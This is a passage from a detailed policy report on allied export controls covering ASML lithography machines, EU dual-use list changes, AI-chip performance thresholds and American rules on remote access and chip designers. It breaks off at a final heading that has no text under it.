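The Dutch order did not cover ASML's NXT:1970i and 1980i immersion machines, whose overlay (the error in aligning a chip's layers) is slightly larger than that of the machines it controlled. They can still make 7-nanometre-class chips, according to Evertiq's *China ‘dissatisfied’ with Dutch controls on ASML chipmaking tools*. In October 2023 the United States claimed control of them by cutting to zero the minimum share of American content that brings a foreign-made machine under its rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's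 *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) applied the zero threshold to immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres.

The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that at first only Japan qualified for the exception for countries that control the machine themselves. The Netherlands followed in September 2024 with an amending order, the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), which used the same overlay range. It took effect the day after publication, leaving no time for another buying rush. The Dutch government expected only nine extra applications at first and five a year after that.

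The transfer of licensing authority from Washington to The Hague also changed the scope of the controls. The American rule had applied only to advanced factories, whereas the Dutch rule covers all exports of these machines from the Netherlands to countries outside the EU, including those to factories that make simple chips. But the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) says that each application will be judged on its merits and that the measure "is not an export ban". The Hague therefore gained authority over more sales and could approve some that Washington would have refused.

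It is hard to say whether the Dutch acted out of conviction or to get rid of the American claim. Their order gives a plausible military reason, but they had left these machines out a year earlier, and they took the new order's overlay limits from the American rule. Just before the announcement, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, complained that the American campaign had become more "economically motivated" and that the national security case was getting harder to make. He was hardly neutral, since his company was losing sales.

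### The December 2024 exemption and later Dutch changes

The agreement left gaps in other equipment too. In December 2024 BIS reported that Chinese companies of concern had kept buying chipmaking equipment made outside the United States. In response, it applied the foreign direct product rule to such equipment but exempted shipments from a list of friendly countries.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists 33 exempt countries in *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742*, including Japan, the United Kingdom and 25 of the 27 EU members, but not South Korea or Taiwan. Countries outside the list must adopt equivalent controls to earn the exemption, but some listed countries did not have to. BIS explained that the listed countries' governments belong to multilateral export control groups and have the authority to control the equipment. Belgium, Greece, Poland and Portugal had not adopted national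 controls under Article 9, but BIS accepted their authority to do so instead.

The exemption depends on where a shipment starts, so a Dutch company that sends equipment to China from a warehouse in Singapore may still need an American licence. BIS can also remove the Netherlands or Japan from the list of exempt countries by amending its own regulations.

Six weeks after the American rule, the Dutch expanded their list again. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), in force from 1 April 2025, added more deposition and cleaning equipment, tools that find tiny defects on wafers, and software that optimises DUV patterns. It also added equipment that raises the output of a controlled immersion machine by at least 1%, which affects upgrades to machines that Chinese factories already own.

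The most recent change brought part of the agreement into EU law. On 15 November 2025 the EU added the newer immersion machines and several other items from the Dutch national list to its common list. The Dutch then removed these items from their national list, as the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) explains, but kept the older immersion machines on it. The table shows which licence ASML needed to ship each group from the Netherlands to an advanced Chinese factory.

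| Period | NXT:2000i and later | NXT:1970i and 1980i |
|---|---|---|
| September to mid-November 2023 | Dutch (national list) | None |
| Mid-November 2023 to September 2024 | Dutch (national list) | American |
| September 2024 to mid-November 2025 | Dutch (national list) | Dutch (national list) |
| Since 15 November 2025 | Dutch (EU list) | Dutch (national list) |

Mathieu Duchâtel of the Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, argued in 2023 that the Dutch should turn their controls into EU controls to reduce the risk of Chinese retaliation. The EU list only partly does this, because Dutch officials still decide on ASML's licences.

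### What the allies' laws allow

The agreement relied on list-based controls because they were the only kind the Netherlands and Japan could readily adopt. The table compares five allies as of early 2025 and draws mostly on CSIS's survey. WMD stands for weapons of mass destruction.

| | List-based controls | End-user controls | End-use controls | Services controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Can add items; has listed chipmaking machines since 2023 | None; needs sanctions law | WMD and some military uses | WMD only |
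| Germany | Can add items; has listed some chipmaking equipment and know-how | None; needs sanctions law | WMD and some military uses | WMD only |
| Japan | Can add items; listed 23 kinds of equipment in 2023 | WMD and certain military uses | WMD and some military uses | WMD only |
| South Korea | Can add items | Yes, but narrower than the American power | WMD and some military uses | WMD only; a law on industrial technology can stop transfers to China |
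| Taiwan | Can add items | Yes, but narrower than the American power | WMD and some military uses | WMD only; other laws restrict help to the Chinese chip industry |

All five governments can put a chipmaking machine on a control list, so a missing entry usually means that a government chose not to list the machine or was slow to do so. CSIS similarly blames the months of delay in 2023 on either poor American diplomacy or weak allied will. In the other columns, the limits come from the law itself.

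South Korea's law on industrial technology has a different purpose from export controls. According to an industry report quoted by CSIS, the government has repeatedly used the law to keep technology out of China when a transfer would have hurt Korean companies' competitiveness, even if the technology had no direct link to weapons. This suggests that Seoul can restrict the chip trade quite firmly when its own industry benefits.

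### Machines already in Chinese factories

Kevin Wolf, a former senior American export control official, told a Senate committee in February 2023 that the agreement would place no controls on Dutch or Japanese citizens who help advanced Chinese factories. He said it would also lack end-user controls and any specific control on helping China build its own chipmaking machines.

To see what the gap over personal help means in practice, suppose a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips bought an NXT:1980i in 2021, before it was on any list. The Dutch rules now affect its upkeep as follows:

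- A replacement part designed specially for the machine needs a Dutch licence, and so does software for it.
- Technical documents necessary for repairing it need a licence too, because EU law counts repair as part of a machine's use.
- A Dutch engineer who flies in to realign the machine, using parts and tools already at the factory, needs no licence under these orders.

An American engineer would need a licence for the same visit. In October 2023, BIS revised its rule so that it would not unduly prevent Americans from working for companies based in closely allied countries, rather than trying to narrow the difference by pursuing Americans who work for foreign toolmakers.

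The gap is wider for machines on no list. In July 2026, The Economist reported in *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* that export controls did not cover most of ASML's older DUV tools or related parts and services. ASML can keep supplying and repairing these without a Dutch licence.

Closing the gap could have a fairly quick effect. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) estimates that Chinese factories' yields would fall after 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. It names no source, and Chinese engineers would presumably learn to do some of the work themselves. To close the gap, the allies would have to adopt the broad American reading of support for weapons of mass destruction or find another legal basis.

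American officials have pressed the Netherlands and others not to renew licences for DUV machines bound for China, according to Techzine's *U.S. concerned about possible ASML EUV leak to China*. The Dutch order also allows the government to withdraw a licence for reasons of foreign and security policy. But withdrawing licences or refusing to renew them cannot stop work that never needed a licence, so some members of Congress want to close that gap through the MATCH Act.

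### What the sales figures show

The EUV control has the clearest result. ASML has built 340 EUV machines, 26 of which are now out of service. It says it knows where each one is and that none is in China. In 2026 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company he was concerned that one might have reached China. Nobody has published evidence for this, and many industry experts told The Economist that it was highly unlikely, though some thought related components might have reached China.

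The record on DUV is much less clear-cut. ASML came to depend far more on China in the first two years after the controls began. China accounted for 14% of its system sales in 2022, the year of the American rules, and 29% in 2023. The share reached 41% in 2024 and fell to 33% in 2025, according to ICT Business' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026*.

The 33% is China's share of ASML's system sales, according to TrendForce, which cites ASML's own presentation. Press reports often treat these percentages as shares of total revenue, which also includes servicing. IO+, for instance, applies the 33% to the €32.7 billion in total net sales given in ASML's *Annual Report 2025*, but the result is not ASML's revenue from China.

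China's share of ASML's sales dropped sharply in 2026, to 19% in the first quarter and 14% in the second, according to CNews' *США принуждают главную мировую компанию в сфере микроэлектроники прекратить сотрудничать с Китаем* (2026). Techzine attributes the first-quarter fall to stricter controls, but this is doubtful because the Dutch order of November 2025 mostly moved existing controls from one list to another. ASML had already forecast that China would make up about 20% of its total sales in 2026, in line with China's share of its order backlog. It also expected much higher EUV sales, none of which could go to China.

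China's share of ASML's system sales can fall even if China buys just as much. If China bought €8 billion of machines in each of two years while ASML's system sales rose from €20 billion to €25 billion, China's share would drop from 40% to 32%. The rise after 2022 is just as hard to interpret, because ASML's percentages do not separate two causes. Chinese companies were stockpiling machines before new controls, and they were also building many factories for ordinary chips, which the agreement was not meant to stop.

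Estimates of the number of machines have a similar problem. IO+ reports that Chinese chipmakers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that over 300 are thought to be running in Chinese factories, but it does not say who made the estimate. The count also does not separate machines that make 7-nanometre processors from those that make chips for washing machines, or machines installed in 2018 from those that arrived under a Dutch licence.

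To judge whether the agreement worked, one would need to know how many advanced chips China makes and how many it would have made without it. There is some evidence on the first. Huawei makes its Ascend AI chips with DUV machines, despite the higher cost and lower yields, which suggests that the controls made advanced chips more expensive for China but did not prevent their production. The controls may also have come too late to limit expansion for a while. IO+ reports that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of growth.

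China has been developing its own lithography machines. In early 2023 CSIS judged that the DUV machines of SMEE, the leading Chinese lithography company, were more than 15 years behind Dutch and Japanese ones. CNews, citing The Information, reported that China had begun series production of DUV machines by July 2026, with five planned for that year and 20 for 2027. At 20 machines a year, it would take well over a decade to replace the 300 or so already in Chinese factories, although production may increase.

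## Common controls adopted outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, 2024 to 2026

The January 2023 agreement on chipmaking equipment involved three governments. Other countries also make equipment, materials and software that Chinese chipmakers want, but Wassenaar requires unanimity, which made it hard to add new items to all their control lists at once. Since 2024 the United States and its allies have coordinated controls outside Wassenaar in two ways. The United States introduced controls that several partners were also adopting, and offered easier trade to countries with the same controls. EU governments began agreeing among themselves on extra items, which the Commission then adds to the EU's common list.

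### What Wassenaar can still agree on

Russia has consistently vetoed additions to the Wassenaar list since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to the law firm Akin's briefing *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025). The changes members do agree on give some indirect evidence for this claim.

Most of the recent changes loosen controls. The National Law Review (2026) reports that the power threshold for one class of industrial laser has doubled to 2 kilowatts. Rechargeable battery cells now need a licence only above 500 watt-hours per kilogram, up from 350, and the entries for underwater vision and lighting systems have been removed. A notable tightening, on machines that build DNA, came from the Australia Group, a separate body for chemical and biological items to which Russia does not belong. This pattern would fit Russia accepting looser controls and refusing new ones, but does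 not prove it, because governments also relax thresholds when ordinary products catch up with them.

### The American rule of September 2024

On 6 September 2024 BIS added 18 entries to its control list and revised nine others. It put most of the new items in a "900 series", whose entry numbers (3A901, for example) mark items that partner countries control but that no multilateral group has agreed on. Besides quantum computers and 3D printers for metal parts, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) covers several items for the chip industry:

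- know-how for making gate-all-around transistors;
- certain dry etching machines, which remove material from a wafer with gas or plasma;
- EUV masks, the plates that carry the pattern an EUV machine prints;
- electron microscopes designed to image chips, and software that turns such images back into a circuit layout;
- chips that work at 4.5 kelvin (about −269 °C) or below, for use in quantum computers.

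The new arrangement for allies did not cover AI processors, the chips that matter most for military AI, because BIS controls them under a separate entry.

BIS gave both military and commercial reasons for the rule. It argued that gate-all-around chips would allow faster and more robust AI for military as well as commercial uses. It wanted to control the microscopes, however, because a company can use them to copy a competitor's chip, and it spoke of protecting innovation in the United States and other supplier countries. Allies with their own chip designers could easily agree to that goal.

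The rule requires an American licence to send these items anywhere in the world, even to an ally. The licence exception, called Implemented Export Controls, lifts the requirement for countries that have adopted equivalent controls, and BIS checks this item by item. In December 2024 it worked as follows for an American company selling a listed etching machine:

- A factory in Germany could buy the machine without an American licence, because Germany controlled the same machine.
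- A research centre in Belgium needed a licence, because Belgium did not control it, but BIS would presume approval, as it does for most Wassenaar members.
- A factory in China needed a licence, and BIS would presume denial.

The reasoning behind the exception is that a licence-free sale to Germany is safe only if Germany would stop the machine from going on to China.

Eight partner countries qualified for at least one item on the first day. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) lists 14 as of 2 December 2024: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, the United Kingdom and eight EU members. The 14 countries had not all adopted the same controls.

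| Item | Eligible partners, December 2024 | Missing from the 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Dry etching machines | 14 | None |
| Electron microscopes for chips | 14 | None |
| Gate-all-around know-how | 13 | New Zealand |
| Chips for very low temperatures | 13 | Spain |
| EUV masks | 5 | All but Finland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK |

South Korea and Taiwan did not qualify for any exemption, although their companies are among the few that can make the most advanced chips. BIS softened the effect with a general licence that let American companies keep sharing gate-all-around know-how with certain existing partners in a wider group of friendly countries, including South Korea and Taiwan. The companies had to report this sharing every year.

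An ally that stayed out faced mostly paperwork and delay, a much weaker incentive to join than the American claim over ASML's older immersion machines had given the Dutch. The exception probably rewarded governments that already wanted the controls more than it persuaded reluctant ones. BIS described the rule as the product of extensive discussions with partners, some of which had acted before the United States did.

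Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Implements Export Controls on Semiconductor, Additive Manufacturing, and Quantum Computing Items* (2024) calls the result "a new plurilateral control regime", meaning one among a group of willing countries. The word "regime" overstates how formal the arrangement is, because the group has no common decision-making body and BIS alone judges whether a country's controls are equivalent. The arrangement is also officially a stopgap, because American law requires the government to seek to add these items to the relevant multilateral list.

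### How the EU adds an item without Wassenaar

Article 17 of the Dual-Use Regulation ties changes in the EU's common control list to commitments that member states have accepted. In keeping with this rule, the Commission's white paper of January 2024 proposed that each EU government accept a commitment to control items that Wassenaar members had not all agreed to control.

The governments first did this on 23 May 2025, when they told the European Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", according to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025). That phrase connects the commitments to the power in Article 17. The legal argument is plausible but somewhat strained. A government can accept a commitment while a member of Wassenaar without Wassenaar having decided anything, but one could also read Article 17 as referring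 only to commitments that the group itself has agreed on. An exporter who lost a sale might test the point in court.

The second round, in 2026, shows how the procedure works in practice:

1. In January a draft of the new list reached national governments. The Austrian Parliament's *2026 Update of the EU Dual Use Control List* (2026) records its arrival on 26 January, the day before a Council working party on dual-use goods was due to meet.
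2. On 15 April the member states informed the Commission that they had accepted further commitments. A revised draft followed the next day, marked for restricted circulation.
3. On 14 September the Commission adopted the new list as a delegated regulation, a type of law that it can make under powers granted by Parliament and the Council.
4. Parliament and the Council had two months to object, and neither stopped it.
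5. The Official Journal published Delegated Regulation 2026/2288 on 19 November, and it took effect the next day.

The whole process took about ten months, compared with the three years that CSIS thinks a Wassenaar listing can take even with goodwill. All 27 governments accepted the commitments in 2025, but if the Commission continues to rely on unanimous support, one member state could still hold up an item, much as Russia does in Wassenaar.

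Parliament and the Council also limited the Commission's power to five years, starting on 9 September 2021. In July 2026 the Commission reported that it had used the power seven times and asked for another five years, which it would get automatically unless Parliament or the Council objected. The Commission adopted the 2026 list five days after the original period ended, so the latest chip controls depend on that extension.

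### The 500 series

Delegated Regulation 2025/2003, in force since 15 November 2025, put the items from the first round in a new "500" series, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*.

The EU control numbers largely follow the American ones, with a 5 in place of the 9. Chips for very low temperatures are in 3A901 on the American list and 3A501 on the European one, with the same limit of 4.5 kelvin. The electron microscopes are in 3B903 and 3B503, and quantum computers are in 4A906 and 4A506. Mondaq's *European Commission Revises Dual-Use List* includes these entries along with others for etching, deposition and EUV equipment, and concludes that the update brings the EU closer to the United States. It also notes that the British government laid similar regulations before Parliament on 17 November 2025, to take effect a month later. Norway uses the EU list in its own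 export control regulation, according to Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026), which expects Norway to copy the 2026 changes too.

The EU went beyond the American rule of September 2024 by including AI processors in its 500 series. The 2025 regulation listed chips with a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 6,000 or more. The 2026 regulation added less powerful data-centre chips if their computing power per unit of area is high enough. It also extended the controls on computers and components containing listed chips to analogue computers, and added the masks for making those chips.

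According to the National Law Review, the 2026 additions for chip factories include:

- atomic layer deposition tools, which build up a film one layer of atoms at a time, for the metals molybdenum and ruthenium;
- four types of equipment used with EUV lithography, such as tools that inspect masks for defects;
- two types of machine for cleaning single wafers.

Some of the new entries resemble earlier national controls. In July 2026 Global Sanctions reported that Finland's national list covered high-performance chips such as graphics processors, and that Spain's covered 3D printing equipment for explosives and similar materials. Four months later the common list included both kinds of item, though the exact definitions may differ. A national control under Article 9 can therefore serve as a trial for an EU-wide one, as the Dutch controls on lithography machines did.

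The updates can also narrow controls. In 2026 the EU stopped controlling the general technology for developing and making quantum computers, but it kept controls on the computers themselves and on the know-how for certain key components.

### How to tell whether a chip needs a licence

TPP measures a chip's peak arithmetic speed, adjusted for the size of the numbers it handles. The regulation defines it as:

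TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length

The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count each multiply-and-add step as two operations. Multiplying the trillions of operations per second listed on a data sheet by the bit length therefore gives the same result. The regulation gives two examples of a chip at the 6,000 threshold, one with 750 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and one with 300 trillion at 16 bits.

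The second example is wrong, because 300 × 16 is 4,800. A chip needs 375 trillion operations per second at 16 bits to reach 6,000. BIS set its own main threshold for AI chips at 4,800 in October 2023, so the drafters may have taken the example from the American text.

If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest value calculated at any of them. The regulation excludes the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for sparse data, where the chip skips zeros.

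A chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000 or more is on the list whatever its size. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 but below 6,000 is on the list only if it is designed for data centres and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the applicable die area, which is the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic dies that use modern three-dimensional transistors.

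A data-centre chip that performs 400 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 400 × 8 = 3,200, so whether and how it is controlled depends on its area.

| Data-centre chip | TPP | Applicable die area | Density | On the EU list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 trillion 8-bit operations, smaller die | 3,200 | 500 mm² | 6.4 | Yes |
| 400 trillion 8-bit operations, larger die | 3,200 | 600 mm² | 5.3 | No |
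| 750 trillion 8-bit operations | 6,000 | Any | Any | Yes |

The density test makes it harder to avoid the control by splitting a powerful chip into smaller ones. If a company divides a chip with a TPP of 8,000 and an area of 800 mm² into four equal parts, each has a TPP of 2,000 but still has a density of 10, so each needs a licence. The company would have to make six parts to get each one's TPP below 1,600, and its customers would then have to connect many more chips.

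A designer can also avoid the control by spreading the same computing power over a larger die. The chip in the table would need a die larger than about 541 mm². This makes each chip more expensive to produce, because fewer large dies fit on a wafer and each is more likely to contain a defect. Adding a cheap die with older, flat transistors would not help, since its area does not count.

Neither TPP nor density takes memory into account. Nvidia's H20 has fast memory that makes it useful for running trained AI models, but its published specifications give it a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, so it is not on the EU list. The data-centre condition can also exempt a chip designed for gaming computers that has the same TPP and density as a listed chip, even if a buyer intends to fill a data centre with it.

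### One list, many licensing policies

The biggest gain is inside the EU. Exporters in member states without national chip controls, such as Belgium, now need a licence for the same etching machines and AI chips as exporters in Germany or the Netherlands. A Chinese buyer can no longer avoid the controls by buying from a member state that has not listed an item. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* also describes the change as a way to keep individual countries from facing foreign pressure alone. Its title overstates the change, because national authorities still issue the licences.

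The lists also make trade among allies easier. The EU's general authorisation EU001 covers exports of 500-series items to ten friendly countries. EU001 names its destinations in advance, whereas the American exception depends on what each country controls, and Belgium qualified for nothing under it in December 2024. The EU list now binds Belgium, so BIS has good reason to extend the exception to all 27 member states for matching items.

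South Korea remains outside EU001. The European quantum industry group QuIC wants the EU to include it, although Ivezic (2026) points out in *Quantum Export Controls* that the group offers no data on how long licences take.

The commitments, which the European Commission describes as promises to control additional items "uniformly", standardize the list of controlled items but not the rules for granting licenses. Suppose a Chinese factory that makes simple chips for cars orders an etching machine that the United States, Germany and Japan have all listed. BIS would presume denial. German officials would weigh the application under the EU's general criteria, and Japan has not adopted a presumption of denial for its chipmaking machines, so the factory might still get the machine.

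The EU can apply a common policy to the items on its list when its governments agree on one. Its sanctions against Russia ban the sale of everything on the common list, with some exceptions, so the ban covered the new chips and tools from the day they were listed. The EU has no such rule for China, and each member state decides case by case.

The new lists do not create end-user controls either. A Chinese company on the American Entity List can still buy unlisted European equipment, unless another control applies. The lists also leave a gap in controls on repairs by European and Japanese engineers.

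Enforcement remains national too. The duty to consult on earlier refusals applies only between EU governments, and neither the American exception nor the 500 series obliges Germany to consult the United States or Japan. This matters especially for AI chips, which are small, valuable and easy to resell. A German customs officer can now see from the common list that a server bound for Malaysia needs a licence. Germany needs intelligence about the buyer and a way to check after delivery to find out whether the server will stay there, and the allies have not agreed to share either.

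## How American chip rules rank allied countries and companies

American officials cannot easily follow a server after delivery either. BIS has twice tried to get around this by making access to AI chips depend on how much it trusts the buyer's country, or the company behind the buyer. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 ranked almost every country in three tiers, but the Trump administration dropped it before anyone had to comply. Its replacement, which took effect on 19 November 2026, singles out fewer countries and gives more weight to where companies are headquartered.

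### The three tiers of January 2025

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule a week before leaving office. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) again cited the risk of AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. But BIS also thought advanced models could bring large economic and social benefits if vetted organisations used them under secure conditions. It therefore required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, with exceptions for users it trusted. It also controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced closed models.

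Globes' *Biden includes Israel in graphics processor export restrictions* lists the 18 close partners in the top tier: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten EU members (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden). The bottom tier, which included China, Russia and Iran, faced an almost complete ban. The middle tier covered all other countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) and about 150 according to Globes' *US chip export rules cancellation unlikely to help Israel soon*.

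A middle-tier country could have imported about 50,000 advanced processors over three years. The limits would barely have affected small buyers, because a company needed a licence only if it wanted more than about 1,700 processors, according to Globes' *Trump administration reaffirms AI chip restrictions on Israel*. Large cloud companies from the top tier could have applied for a special status, which would have let them put up to 7% of their AI computing power in any one country outside that tier. Those based in the United States would also have had to keep at least half of their computing power there. An American company with 400,000 processors would have had to keep 200,000 in the United States and could have put at most 28,000 in Poland.

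The criteria for placing a country in a tier are less clear. BIS referred to destinations that raise no national security or foreign policy concerns, which gives a government little guidance on how to move up. Globes suggested that the middle-tier countries all left exports to China unregulated and allowed Chinese investment in critical infrastructure. The first claim cannot be right for Poland, which applies the same EU control list as Belgium. Belgium was in the top tier and Poland was not, although neither had added national controls.

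### A border through the single market

The rule left 17 of the 27 EU members outside the top tier. On the day BIS published it, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, the European commissioners for technology and trade, said they were concerned about restrictions on some member states and their companies. They called the EU an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

The tiers fitted badly with the EU's single market. A company without special status could have built a data centre with 60,000 processors in Germany, but in Poland the same project would have exceeded the whole country's three-year allowance. Investors would have had a reason unrelated to electricity, land or customers to choose Germany. The limit would also have been hard to enforce, because a truck can take processors from Frankfurt to Warsaw without passing a customs post.

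In May 2025, shortly before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called overly complex and bureaucratic. Globes attributes the decision to a pressure campaign by Nvidia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The two Gulf states felt that the rule ignored their special relations with Washington.

The decision removed the caps but opened a gap in the controls on China. Quartz (2026) cites a Reuters report in which one anonymous source in the chip supply chain estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips had gone through the gap in about a year. Nvidia said that later guidance from the Commerce Department did not affect the company, because the department had already told it by letter that it needed licences.

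### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them, by renting computing power from a data centre in another country. BIS had advised that its export rules did not cover the sale of such a service. It changed its position in November 2026 with an interim final rule, a type of rule that takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and adds three sets of controls, on data centres, five countries and chip designers.

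The data-centre control applies worldwide, including in countries formerly in the top tier. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The same limit applies to customers from Macau and the other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centres that share work, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by splitting one system between several buildings.

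To turn the limit into a number of chips, take Nvidia's B200, a data-centre processor from its Blackwell generation. It performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 4,500 × 8 = 36,000. The calculation is then:

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 chips

That is about 42 of the usual eight-chip servers. For the older H100 or H200, the figure is about 750, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the limit notably low, since the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much computing power without a licence.

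Suppose a German company runs a data centre near Frankfurt with 1,000 B200s, and a Chinese online retailer wants to rent some of them:

1. The retailer rents 200 chips to train a chatbot. They have a TPP of 7.2 million, so the German company needs no licence.
2. The retailer asks for 400, which makes 14.4 million. The German company now needs permission from Washington, even if the chips arrived in Frankfurt long before, because BIS treats the new use as a new transfer.
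3. If the retailer uses the chips only to recommend products to shoppers, the licence requirement falls away, provided that BIS receives a report. A chatbot does not qualify, because the exemption excludes systems that generate text.

Using a Singaporean intermediary to train the chatbot would not help the retailer. Suppliers must ask foreign data centres how they check their customers, including who owns or controls them. If a data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until about mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

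A Chinese company could still rent 300 B200s from each of ten unconnected operators, because each rental would be below the limit of 12 million TPP. It could not easily train one very large model on such scattered chips, but it could run finished models on them. It would also have to use no more than half of each data centre's computing power, because BIS interprets an older rule as requiring a licence above that share.

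A court might not accept all of this. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over cloud services, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. Congress has not passed the bill. BIS has a firmer claim over the chips themselves, since it kept its foreign direct product rule worldwide for AI chips and the foreign-made servers that contain them.

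### Licences for five countries

The second set of controls requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use. BIS chose these countries because it sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent there will be diverted to prohibited users. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security staff.

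Companies with an American headquarters or parent do not need the licence if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports listing the product, quantity, TPP and parties to each sale. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore receive processors if its supplier files these reports, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for BIS to decide on a licence.

The table compares the two rules for a local company that buys advanced chips and does not sell computing power to Chinese customers.

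| Buyer's country | AI Diffusion Rule (not enforced) | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | No cap | No licence |
| Poland | Cap | No licence |
| Israel | Cap | No licence |
| Singapore | Cap | Licence, decided case by case |
| Saudi Arabia | Cap | Licence, presumption of approval |
| UAE | Cap | Licence with a presumption of approval, or none if all parties have prior approval |
| China | Almost complete ban | Presumption of denial, except for some less powerful chips |

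The rules now treat Poland and Germany the same way, so they no longer divide the single market. Their treatment of the Gulf states is more surprising. Saudi Arabia is in a country group that BIS created because of missile technology, but according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), BIS presumes it will approve licences for that group. BIS makes no such presumption for Singapore.

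### Approved and authorized chip designers

The third set of controls ranks the companies that design chips. A foundry, a company such as TSMC that makes chips to other companies' designs, may not know what the finished chips will do. BIS therefore presumes that certain advanced logic chips are AI data-centre chips unless the foundry can show otherwise. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) added procedures for foundries and packaging companies to check their customers.

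A designer can now earn trust by becoming "approved", which requires BIS to accept that particular company, or by qualifying as "authorized", which depends partly on where it is headquartered. If it is neither, the foundry needs a licence to ship the designer's advanced AI chips to any country. BIS also made it harder for foundries to overcome the presumption when the designer or its parent is in one of the five newly licensed countries or in one of several country groups that BIS already restricted. BIS wants to know when companies from these places use advanced factories elsewhere.

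Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorized. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that only companies from Taiwan or from BIS's country groups A:1 and A:5 are eligible. Israel is in neither group. Group A:1 broadly follows membership of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which Israel has never joined, and group A:5 is BIS's list of close partners.

A start-up in Warsaw and another in Tel Aviv might both have TSMC make an AI processor for a customer in Germany. The Polish company can apply to be an authorized designer, but unless the Israeli company is already approved, TSMC needs an American licence to deliver its chips. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers without that approval. Oddly, an Israeli company can buy Nvidia's processors without a licence but may have trouble getting chips it designed itself.

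The start-up cannot change its country's group. Israel could apply to join Wassenaar, but any member, including Russia, could block its admission. BIS could solve the problem much faster by adding Israel to group A:5, or by naming it separately as it did with Taiwan.

### Smuggling and the case for ranking

Washington's main argument is that chips have been leaking through countries with friendly governments. The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company and major Nvidia customer. It is accused of diverting restricted chips to China, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*, and Singapore is investigating it over suspected false declarations about servers. The United States has also blacklisted several companies in the region, including three it called Malaysian, though Malaysia says only two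 of them are.

Gaps in Malaysia's records lend some support to the American case. In The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, says his ministry does not yet have details of data centres' customers in China. An analyst at MBSB Research found this understandable, since operators had never had to disclose this information and companies that only rent out buildings and power may not know who is using the computers inside. A government that does not know who uses its data centres will struggle to convince BIS that none of the users is Chinese. But the governments of Germany and Japan, which BIS left off the list, may not know either.

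Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, objects in CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* that the country began looking into Megaspeed in February 2025, about four months before it realised that BIS was also interested in the company. Singapore later asked for American help and for information from Supermicro, the American maker of the servers, but the company provided very little. Teo declined to speculate about why American agencies might withhold information. If her account is right, part of the enforcement problem lay in the United States.

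Malaysia's objection is mostly economic. Data centres made up 35% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. The bank CIMB estimates that, in the worst case, the American rule could reduce Malaysia's growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points (The Straits Times, *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*). This case assumes that data centres suffer six months of disruption and a quarter of ongoing construction is postponed.

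### How a country can improve its rank

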